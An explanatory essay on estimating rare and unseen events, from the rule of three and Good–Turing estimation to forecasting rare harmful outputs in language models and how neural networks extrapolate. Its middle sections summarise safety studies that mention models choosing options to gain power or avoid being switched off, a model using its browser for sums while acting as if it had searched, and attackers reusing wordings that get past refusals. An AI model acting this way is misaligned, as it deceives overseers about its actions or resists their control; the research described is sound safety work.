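An explanation still rests on assumptions, but it states them in a form that other people can criticise, which is an advantage. Popper claimed no more than this for scientific theories. If an engineer writes down that every pedestrian moves on legs, a colleague can quickly object that some use wheels, and then photograph a few. When the detector learns the same assumption from its examples, nobody has written it down, so the colleague has no stated claim to object to.

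## What a sample can say about rare and unseen events

Even if every situation a system meets in use comes from the training distribution, and each case is independent of the others, the training data may lack some of those situations, because a sample is finite and some situations are rare. Under these assumptions, though, the developer can estimate from the data how much is missing.

### The chance of missing an event

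An event with probability *p* fails to occur in a single observation with probability 1 − *p*. For independent observations these probabilities multiply, so the chance that *n* observations all lack the event is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*),

where the approximation is good for small *p*.

Suppose a car meets an oil spill on one trip in 10,000. A record of 10,000 trips contains one spill on average, but there is a 37 per cent chance that it contains none. With 30,000 trips the chance of none is 5 per cent, and with 100,000 it is about 1 in 22,000. A sample therefore has to be several times longer than the average wait for an event before it can be relied on to contain it. A sample is as likely to miss a fatal event as a trivial one of the same frequency.

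These figures apply to a single event chosen in advance. If there are 1,000 different events, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per trip, then on average about 50 of them will not occur in 30,000 trips.

### The rule of three

A developer whose tests have turned up no failures has the opposite question: how common could failures still be? If the true failure rate is *p*, then *n* trials in a row succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer looks for the rate at which such a clean run becomes implausible, usually taken as a 5 per cent chance:

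(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, which leaves *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and they call 3/*n* a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 clean trials the rate could still plausibly be 1 in 1,000. A detector with that rate would make 1,000 mistakes a day in a fleet that meets a million objects. Bringing the bound down to one in a million takes 3 million clean trials, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs among them. (The same arithmetic explains why self-driving cars need so many test miles.)

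The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, fewer than one test in twenty would show no failures. It does not mean that the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95 per cent probability, which would depend on how plausible different rates were before the test. The bound applies only to the system that was tested. A developer who finds a failure, retrains the system and reruns the same trials cannot count them as new evidence, because the system has now been fitted to them.

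### What a learning guarantee permits

The formula for a missed event is also behind the best-known guarantee in learning theory, which goes back to work by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984. A learner is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, if with probability at least 1 − *δ* it produces a rule whose error is at most *ε*. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set *H* containing |*H*| rules, and picks any rule that fits all *n* training examples. It meets the standard if

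*n* ≥ (1/*ε*)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)).

To see why, call a rule bad if its error is above *ε*. A bad rule gets a random example right with probability below 1 − *ε*, so it fits all *n* examples with probability below (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−*εn*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all *n* examples is at most |*H*|e^(−*εn*). Requiring this to be at most *δ* and solving for *n* gives the bound.

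With 2²⁰ rules (about a million), *δ* = 0.01 and *ε* = 0.001, ln|*H*| is 13.86 and ln(1/*δ*) is 4.61. The learner therefore needs 1,000 × 18.47, or about 18,500, examples. Doubling the number of rules adds only 693 examples. But a large neural network with a billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each can express up to 2^(16 billion) rules, for which the same calculation gives about 11 trillion examples. Such networks often generalise well with far fewer, which this theorem doesn't explain.

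The guarantee limits only the average error over the training distribution. A rule with an error of 0.1 per cent might spread its mistakes evenly over all objects, or it might get every member of a group that makes up 0.1 per cent of objects wrong and make no other mistakes. In general, if a group's share of all objects is *g*, an overall error of *ε* allows an error of up to *ε*/*g* within the group.

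To guarantee at most 1 per cent error within a group whose share is 0.1 per cent, the developer would have to set *ε* to 0.00001, which takes about 1.85 million random examples. Only about 1,850 of those would show the group. Applying the theorem to the group alone also gives about 1,850, so a developer who deliberately photographs the group gets the same assurance about it from a thousandth as many pictures, but has to know that the group exists.

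A held-out test set from the same source tends to lack the same rare cases as the training set. If a kind of object has a probability of 1 in 100,000, a training set of 18,500 examples has an 83 per cent chance of lacking it, and so does a test set of the same size. The chance that both lack it is 69 per cent, and the chance that the training set lacks it but the test set contains it is 14 per cent. Even then, the object will usually appear only once, and one wrong answer in 18,500 is easy to dismiss as a bad label.

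### Good–Turing estimation

A developer can apply the formulas so far only to an event, or a group, that somebody has named. It would be more useful to know the missing mass, the total probability of all kinds of situation that have not yet appeared in the sample. This is the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It sounds impossible to estimate from data that contain none of those kinds, but Alan Turing found a way during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Count the kinds that appear exactly once in the sample, call this number *N*₁, and divide by the size of the sample:

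missing mass ≈ *N*₁/*n*.

Only an observation whose kind appears exactly once in the sample would still have been new if it had come last. *N*₁ of the *n* observations are like this, so *N*₁/*n* is a sensible guess at the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind.

The algebra agrees. A kind with probability *p*ₖ adds *p*ₖ to the missing mass if the sample lacks it, so the expected missing mass is Σ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)ⁿ. The same kind appears exactly once with probability *np*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by *n* gives

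E[*N*₁/*n*] = Σ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is exactly the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 observations. One more observation changes it by at most 1/*n*. Nobody has to know the probabilities *p*ₖ, or how many kinds there are.

Shakespeare's known works, whose vocabulary Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted studied in 1976, run to 884,647 words, and 14,376 different words appear in them only once. The estimated missing mass is 14,376/884,647, or 1.6 per cent, so in a newly discovered play about one word in 60 would at first be one he had not used before. The estimate is fairly precise, with a typical error of about 0.02 percentage points if words were independent draws, which they are not quite. But it doesn't identify any of the new words. Similarly, a developer could learn that 1.6 per cent of future objects will be of unfamiliar kinds without knowing what to photograph.

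The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If a car's log sorts objects into "car", "cyclist", "pedestrian" and a few others, no category will appear exactly once, and the estimated missing mass will be zero. A wheelchair user would be logged as a pedestrian. If every combination of objects on a street counts as a separate kind, almost every scene is unique, *N*₁ is nearly *n*, and the estimate is close to 100 per cent. Both estimates are correct for the kinds they use. For safety, the developer would want to group situations that the system handles in the same way, but that requires knowing which rule the system has learned, and usually nobody does.

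No colour appears exactly once among European swans, so Good–Turing gives them a missing mass of zero, which is about right for Europe.

### Heavy tails

Two environments can have the same overall rate of rare events and still need very different amounts of data. Suppose that in one city 1 per cent of observations belong to 100 rare kinds, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. In another city rare observations also make up 1 per cent, but they are spread over 10,000 kinds, each with a probability of 1 in a million. Developers collect 100,000 observations in each city.

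| After 100,000 observations | 100 kinds, each 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 kinds, each 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given rare kind is still unseen | 0.005% | 90% |
| Rare kinds still unseen, on average | almost none | 9,048 |
| Rare kinds seen exactly once, on average | almost none | 905 |
| Missing mass | under 0.0001% | 0.90% |

Suppose the system fails on every rare kind until its developers have seen an example, after which they fix it perfectly. Both cities start with a failure rate of 1 per cent. After 100,000 observations, the first city has practically no failures left, while the second still has a rate of 0.90 per cent. Another 900,000 observations would reduce that to 0.37 per cent. Good–Turing estimation does at least distinguish the cities, since the second has 905 kinds seen once in 100,000 observations, which gives an estimate of 0.905 per cent.

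Statisticians call a distribution like the second city's heavy-tailed. Koopman expects the open road to have this kind of distribution, with a huge number of events that are each too unlikely to turn up in training but together too common to ignore. He doubts that anyone will collect enough of them in the foreseeable future, partly because the world keeps changing. He thinks developers should ask whether they can catch enough rare events to accept the risk from the rest.

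Rare events in real environments usually vary in frequency. In a common model, the *k*-th most frequent kind of event has a probability proportional to 1/*k*². The missing mass then shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data. Early progress is quick, and extrapolating from it greatly underestimates how much data later progress will need.

### Predicting how many new kinds will turn up

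A developer planning another year of data collection may want to know how many new kinds of event it would reveal. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) describes this as extending the missing-mass problem from the next observation to many future ones. Ecologists call it the unseen species problem. Molecular biologists face it when they estimate how many distinct molecules in a DNA sample they have yet to read.

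Good and G. H. Toulmin found a formula in 1956. If *Nᵢ* is the number of kinds seen exactly *i* times, and the new sample is *t* times as large as the old one, the expected number of new kinds is about

*tN*₁ − *t*²*N*₂ + *t*³*N*₃ − …

In the second city, the next 100,000 observations (*t* = 1) should include roughly 861 new kinds (905 − 45 + 1.5), and a direct calculation from the probabilities also gives 861. Efron and Thisted estimated that a second body of Shakespeare's work as large as the first would contain about 11,400 new words.

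The formula works well up to *t* = 1 but then becomes very inaccurate, because the powers of *t* grow so fast. At *t* = 3, a single kind that appeared ten times changes the estimate by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Efron and Thisted reduced the influence of the later terms, which worked in practice, but they had no proof that it would. In *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015), Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu found a class of estimators that provably work for *t* up to a multiple of log *n*, and proved that no method can do better in general.

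This limit is rather strict because it grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is 11.5 and that of 100 million is 18.4, so a developer who collects a thousand times more data can extrapolate to less than twice as large a multiple of the data already collected. If a company has tested its system on 100,000 cases and its users will produce 10 billion more, then *t*, the ratio of new cases to tested ones, is 100,000. No estimator can reliably predict how many new kinds of cases those users will bring without a further assumption about the shape of the tail.

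### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Companies that run language models, the programs behind chatbots, are in roughly this position. They test a new model on hundreds or thousands of queries, and users then send billions a day. A language model also chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse the same dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how likely small models were to produce a particular one-word output that was too rare to find by random sampling. They specified the input distribution formally and compared methods that search for inputs leading to the output with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity.

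In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) took on the more realistic problem of using a few hundred test queries that have produced no harm to forecast how bad the worst of many thousands of later queries would be. The rule of three gives a weak answer because it uses only whether each trial failed. Jones and colleagues got more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. This measure distinguishes a query with a one-in-a-million chance from one with a one-in-a-thousand chance, though both may look safe.

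The researchers then looked at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one query in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, suggests that under fairly general conditions −ln *Q*(*n*) falls as a power of *n*. Plotted against *n* with both axes logarithmic, −ln *Q*(*n*) is then a straight line. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extended it to larger *n*.

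Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, two-thirds of its earlier value. If it keeps shrinking by that ratio with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.67 for the worst query in 10,000, a probability of about 1 in 460, and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have produced no examples of the behavior.

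For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had one language model write queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, 100,000 queries for each. They measured how likely several versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, were to give a particular harmful answer to each query. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others by fitting a line to the ten highest scores. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time overall, and 86 per cent of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake, and the bell curve did so 72 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for their method.

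These are good results for such a long extrapolation, but the misses were large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If 72 per cent of the same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders, a factor of about 3,000.

The researchers also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of *n* queries produces the harmful answer when each gets a single response:

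1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

This is the missed-event formula again, with a different probability for each query. The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous. A hundred thousand queries, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, give a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Forecasts that extrapolated from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000 were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

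Jones and colleagues also tried the method on less hostile queries. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions like those a business might give its chatbot, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to gain power or avoid being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 on the questions that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made the bad option the more likely choice. The researchers caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended use.

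The straight line only works if the queries behind the future maximum resemble those that produced the ten highest test results. Suppose one query in 50,000 is in an unusual format that the model handles very badly. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 98 per cent chance of containing none in that format, while 90,000 queries have an 83 per cent chance of containing at least one. If the format is missing from the test set but appears later, the forecast will be much too low, and nothing in the test set will show it. Some of the large misses may have arisen this way. Jones and colleagues warn that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and that a line fitted to only ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test set.

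### Methods from 2026

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed wording of a harmful answer, because sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to cover harmful answers in general with less computation. They first put 313 harmful requests to five models to show how much testing a single answer can miss. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 per cent of them.

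Importance sampling estimates how often a model behaves badly by sampling from an altered copy that does so more often, then correcting for the alteration. Suppose the copy gives a harmful answer one time in 10 and the original gives the same answer one time in 10,000. Each harmful answer from the copy then counts as a thousandth of one. Five hundred samples from the copy contain about 50 harmful answers, which after this weighting give the right estimate of 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original would contain none 95 per cent of the time. In practice the method has matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

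In a forum post on the same problem, Pernice and Aranguri measured how often a rare behaviour occurs in blends of a model and a less safe version of it, then extrapolated the trend to the original model. They report needing up to 30 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling. They tested this on a single small model and say the trend may not hold elsewhere.

Angell and colleagues also reworded each request 25 times without trying to trick the model, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request it went from about one in 8 million to 28 per cent. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the chance for another. By measuring 30 per cent of the reworded requests, they did reliably forecast the worst case in the other 70 per cent. But they split the 7,725 wordings at random, so nearly every request in the second group also appeared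 in the first with different wording. The test shows that the method can predict results for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting results for new requests.

OpenAI has taken a more direct approach. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations from a previous model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies fell into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour. Across three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, the team froze its forecasts before looking at the results. On average, these forecasts were as accurate as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But the simulation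 came closer than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

Simulation does little to reveal the rarest events, as Williams and colleagues point out. According to the missed-event formula, a simulation of one million conversations has a 90 per cent chance of missing a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. They set the threshold for detecting a new type of misbehaviour at about 0.003 per cent of conversations, the same figure the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations without any misbehaviour.

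Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the frequency of rarer events in stages. They measured how often a random prompt makes a model produce an answer of at least 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they started with 1,000 prompts and kept the 10 per cent that produced the longest answers, all above 878 tokens. They generated variations of those prompts, again kept the top 10 per cent, and then repeated the process once more, which raised the threshold to 8,118 tokens. Of the final set, 33.5 per cent reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The method used 3,700 prompts, and plain random sampling with the same number would have found about one such answer. Eshra and colleagues checked their method against direct sampling in four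 cases with more frequent events, and do not claim that it is proven accurate for much rarer ones.

### What the forecasts assume about future queries

All these methods estimate a probability under some distribution of queries, and a different distribution can give a very different number for the same model. Eshra and colleagues measured this effect with random prompts generated from a language model's vocabulary, which they could swap for another. A model made by NVIDIA produced more than 20,000 tokens in response to 54.5 per cent of one set of prompts and 0.93 per cent of another. They conclude that a model has no failure rate independent of the prompts it is given, and warn against reading their figures as rates for real users, who do not type random strings of tokens.

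Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test queries and future queries come from the same distribution. They hope that past queries will be representative for many kinds of risk, and leave changes in the distribution to later work. Real conversations are a better guide than invented ones, especially when they are recent. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's recent traffic with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

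That is a modest loss for conversations at least a year older. Changes in what users asked caused few of the large errors in the OpenAI study. The worst forecast was for a behavior the team calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but after release there were 35.2. The team traced most of the error to differences between the simulated software and the real product. They calculate that without those differences, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

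For ordinary chat over a few months, the assumption that the future resembles the past seems to have held fairly well. Williams and colleagues do not expect it to hold after a sudden change in what a model can do. If a new version can send emails or make payments, users will ask for things that appear in no earlier conversation, so replaying old conversations will not show how the model handles them.

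Attackers are a harder case because they choose their queries in response to the model. Someone who finds a wording that gets past a model's refusals can reuse it and post it online, and a query with a probability of one in 10 million last month may then arrive thousands of times a day. A sample taken before the discovery could not have reflected the new frequency. Jones and colleagues suggest running their forecasts continuously on live queries after release, which would keep the sample as recent as possible.

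## What neural networks do with unfamiliar inputs

A neural network has no built-in way to decline an input. It multiplies and adds whatever numbers it receives, as it did in training, and produces an answer. If the input lies outside the support of the training distribution, the training examples do not determine that answer. The answer depends instead on the network's units, on how the designers trained it and penalised its mistakes, and partly on chance.

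### Straight lines beyond the data

Designers build many networks from ReLU units (short for rectified linear units), which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. A network with one input *x* and a single layer of these units computes

*f*(*x*) = *c* + Σ *a*ᵢ max(0, *w*ᵢ*x* + *b*ᵢ).

Each term in the sum is flat on one side of some point and slopes on the other, so its graph has one bend. The graph of *f* therefore consists of straight pieces joined at bends, and training moves the bends to where they help fit the examples. Extra layers allow more bends, but the number is always finite, so the graph continues in a straight line beyond the last one.

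Suppose such a network has learned *y* = *x*² from examples between −1 and 1, and continues beyond *x* = 1 in a straight line with slope 2, the slope of the true curve at that point. It then predicts 2*x* − 1, so its error is (*x* − 1)². The error is 0.01 at *x* = 1.1, 1 at *x* = 2 and 81 at *x* = 10, where the network predicts 19 and the true value is 100. The network is almost as accurate just outside the data as inside it, and its output does not show where it stops being reliable.

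A ReLU network has a finite number of bends, so it must become straight eventually. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that this happens almost immediately outside the training range. They trained networks on curved functions and found that straight lines, fitted along rays from the origin, accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the predictions outside that range. They also proved that the slope of a two-layer network approaches a constant, with an error inversely proportional to the distance from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps, but the experiments gave the same pattern for ordinary networks of various depths and widths. These networks got quadratics, cosines and square roots wrong outside the training range.

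The networks did well outside the training range when the true function was a straight line, provided that the training examples lay in every direction from the origin. When the researchers held one input constant during training, or allowed only negative values, the errors outside the range became much larger. Xu and colleagues connect this to spurious correlations. If every camel in a collection of photographs stands in a desert, a network trained on the collection never sees a camel in a green field and may extrapolate wrongly to that combination.

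Other kinds of unit extend the data in other ways. A two-layer network whose units square their input extrapolates *y* = *x*² well, but a four-layer one does not, because squaring a square produces higher powers. The choice of unit is an inductive bias, and it helps when it suits the problem. A designer who understands the problem can choose a bias that suits it. For example, a program can find the shortest route through a road network by repeatedly adding distances and taking the smallest total. If the designer builds in the step of taking the smallest total, the neural network has to learn only the addition, which is a straight-line function. Xu and colleagues found that neural networks built on this principle could handle graphs of sizes and structures that were not in the training data.

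### Confidence far from the data

A classifier computes a score *f*ₖ for each class *k* and usually converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

confidence in class *k* = e^(*f*ₖ) / Σᵣ e^(*f*ᵣ).

With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 1 gives 73 per cent confidence in the higher-scoring class, a gap of 5 gives 99.3 per cent and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 per cent. Far from the data, each score of a ReLU network follows a straight line, so two scores with different slopes move apart without limit and the confidence approaches 100 per cent.

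Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input eventually makes a ReLU network nearly certain of some class, for any number of classes. The proof assumes only that no two classes have scores with exactly the same slopes. They tested the result on images of random noise, multiplying the pixel values until the network was 99.9 per cent confident of some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object.

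Most of the multiplied images were no longer valid, because pixel brightness has a maximum. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to photographs, though it does apply to any input without an upper limit. Hein and colleagues also tested their networks on ordinary images of things that belonged to none of the networks' classes. The CIFAR-10 network had ten classes, so complete uncertainty would be a confidence of 10 per cent. Its average confidence was 94.9 per cent on new photographs of those classes, 80 per cent on pictures of house numbers and 82.5 per cent on noise.

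Training can change how a network responds to unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set, altering them to make the network as confident as possible, and penalised it for that confidence. Its average confidence on house numbers fell from 80 to 26 per cent. But it stayed at 76.4 per cent on photographs of a hundred other kinds of object, which look much more like the training photographs.

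### Drift towards a constant

Some later experiments gave a more reassuring picture. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, fed networks images with more and more noise, or sketches instead of photographs, and found that the outputs drifted towards one constant answer. It was close to the answer that would do best on the training data for someone who had to give the same answer every time without looking at the input:

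the constant *c* that minimises (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*c*, *y*ᵢ),

where *L* is the penalty used in training. For an ordinary classifier, this constant is the list of class frequencies in the training data. With ten equally common classes it gives each of them 10 per cent, so the drift makes the network less confident. Kang and colleagues observed it on eight datasets, which included both images and text, and with three different penalties.

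They traced the drift to the way a signal passes through the layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds some constants. After training, the weights respond strongly to a few patterns that distinguish the training examples. An unfamiliar image usually contains less of those patterns, so its signal weakens from layer to layer while the added constants stay the same. Eventually the constants dominate the output, and in trained networks they add up to roughly the constant answer.

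This is compatible with the theorem about growing confidence. Multiplying an input by a large number strengthens its signal, whereas heavy noise or a change of style usually weakens it. One would therefore expect a network to be overconfident when a measured quantity is far outside its training range, and to drift towards the constant when familiar patterns fade. The house numbers fit the second case, since the network was less confident about them than about its own classes, though its confidence was still 80 per cent, far above 10 per cent.

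There are exceptions even among images. Kang and colleagues found that adversarial images, which are altered slightly to mislead the network, produce a stronger signal than the originals. They also tested a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces had the usual effect, but speckled noise made the network predict higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus happen to contain a pattern that the network responds to strongly. Kang and colleagues cannot yet predict which inputs will do this.

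The constant answer is also cautious only as measured by the penalty used in training. If 95 per cent of the objects in a pedestrian detector's training data are not pedestrians, its constant answer is a 5 per cent chance of a pedestrian. A car that brakes only when the chance is above 50 per cent would drive on. Designers can choose a penalty that leads to a safer constant answer. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action, with 1 point for naming the right class out of ten, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so abstaining is the best constant answer. As the images became less like the training images, this network abstained more often, while an ordinary classifier almost never did.

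### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Training starts from random numbers, so developers can get a different network from the same data by changing the random seed. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues asked how much the seed matters. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data.

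An epidemic is a simple example. If each infected person infects *β* others a day and stays infectious for *D* days, early case numbers grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, and the early data can be used to estimate only this rate. It is 0.2 a day both when *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when *β* = 1.2 and *D* = 1. In the standard model, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 1.5 per cent at the peak of the second. A program that fits *β* and *D* to early cases may return either pair, depending on where its search starts.

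D'Amour and colleagues trained an image-recognition network, ResNet-50, fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and changed only the random seed. On the standard test, all 50 networks got about 75.9 per cent right, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The standard score did not predict which networks would do better on the pixelated photographs.

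The networks were also tested on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Overall accuracy varied little between networks, but pairs of networks gave different answers for 51 per cent of the photographs on average, compared with 25 per cent for standard photographs of the same kinds of object. Two networks with the same overall score can therefore fail on quite different objects.

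A medical example is closer to a case of missing training data. D'Amour and colleagues trained a network to detect diabetic eye disease, making ten versions that differed only in the random start of the last training stage. On photographs from four types of camera represented in the training data, the probabilities given by two of these versions matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well. On a fifth type, absent from the training data, the two versions behaved quite differently. A hospital using the fifth type could not have told from the test on the first four which version it had.

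Random seeds do not explain every failure of this kind. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink was useful evidence in the training data, so any network that fitted those data as well as possible would use it, whatever the seed. When a failure is due to underspecification, by contrast, some versions of the network already behave well. Developers can find them by testing every version under the new conditions, but only if they know what those conditions are.

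### What broad pretraining changes

These experiments, from 2018 to 2023, are already dated because the field moves quickly, and most of them tested networks trained for one narrow task. The leading systems of 2025 and 2026 are first pretrained on an enormous range of material. D'Amour and colleagues had already tested an early case, an image network pretrained on a much larger collection of pictures. Its accuracy on pixelated photographs was 55.5 per cent, compared with 19.7 per cent without the larger collection. But the seed still mattered, since the standard deviation between versions was 1.9 points on photographs with very low contrast and only 0.1 on the standard test.

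Pretraining may help simply because it leaves fewer things unfamiliar. A model pretrained on text and pictures of wheelchairs may recognise a wheelchair user even if the data for its driving task contain none. This only works for things that somebody has recorded. Everything Europeans had written by 1696, for example, would have given a model many statements that swans are white. A general ability to deal with things absent from all of a model's data would be more significant, but the evidence that pretraining provides one is mixed. This is partly because companies rarely publish what their training data contain, so outsiders cannot easily tell what is new to a model.

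Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided that difficulty by training language models from scratch on artificial puzzles. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The puzzles used two operations on short strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. Each puzzle applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the steps and the result.

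A model trained to apply combinations of two operations to strings of letters was right every time on combinations it had seen in training. When one combination, moving the first letter to the end twice, was left out of training, the model wrote the correct steps every time but gave the right final answer only 0.01 per cent of the time, even though it had practised that operation together with the other one. In another test, the model had learned the two operations in only one order and had to apply them in the opposite order. It wrote the wrong steps every time but always got the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four.

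Most of these models were small, but Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models, with 8 billion and 14 billion adjustable numbers, on the same kind of puzzle and found similar trends. They conclude that such reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem,

error in use ≤ error in training + 2*B*Δ + a term that shrinks with more data,

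where *B* is the largest possible loss on one example and Δ measures the difference between the two distributions, from 0 for none to 1 for no overlap. But this is only an upper limit, so a large Δ allows a large error without requiring one. If the distributions do not overlap at all, the limit is at least 2*B*, twice the worst loss that can occur, and so it excludes nothing. The case for the mirage therefore rests on the experiments, which show that failure on new combinations is possible even when every part is familiar. They do not show that it is unavoidable, and the models recovered quickly once about 3 in 20,000 of their fine-tuning examples were of the new kind.

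### The ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC-AGI is a series of tests meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. The first version, from 2019, consists of coloured-grid puzzles, each with its own rule that the solver has to infer from a few examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that language models that do not reason before answering still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. Models that do reason made rapid progress on them from late 2024, which suggests that broad pretraining was not enough by itself.

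ARC-AGI-3, the third version, consists of short games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to work out how to win by trying things. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both with no more than half the code of two separate programs. Players score higher the fewer actions they need compared with people.

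Humans can solve all the games, but in March 2026 leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from the same month, took the large gap between people and machines on an earlier preview of the games as a sign that even systems that reason well on fixed puzzles cannot learn autonomously. Six months later the gap had largely closed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on unpublished games.

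This figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With this harness, every model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Many of its failures on the standard harness therefore seem to have come from what it kept in its notes, not from an inability to work out the games. With the second harness, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

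Astra's notes suggest how it managed this. It made up a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, which rules they seemed to follow and which moves it planned next. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, then added rules for combat and moving guards as it met them, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

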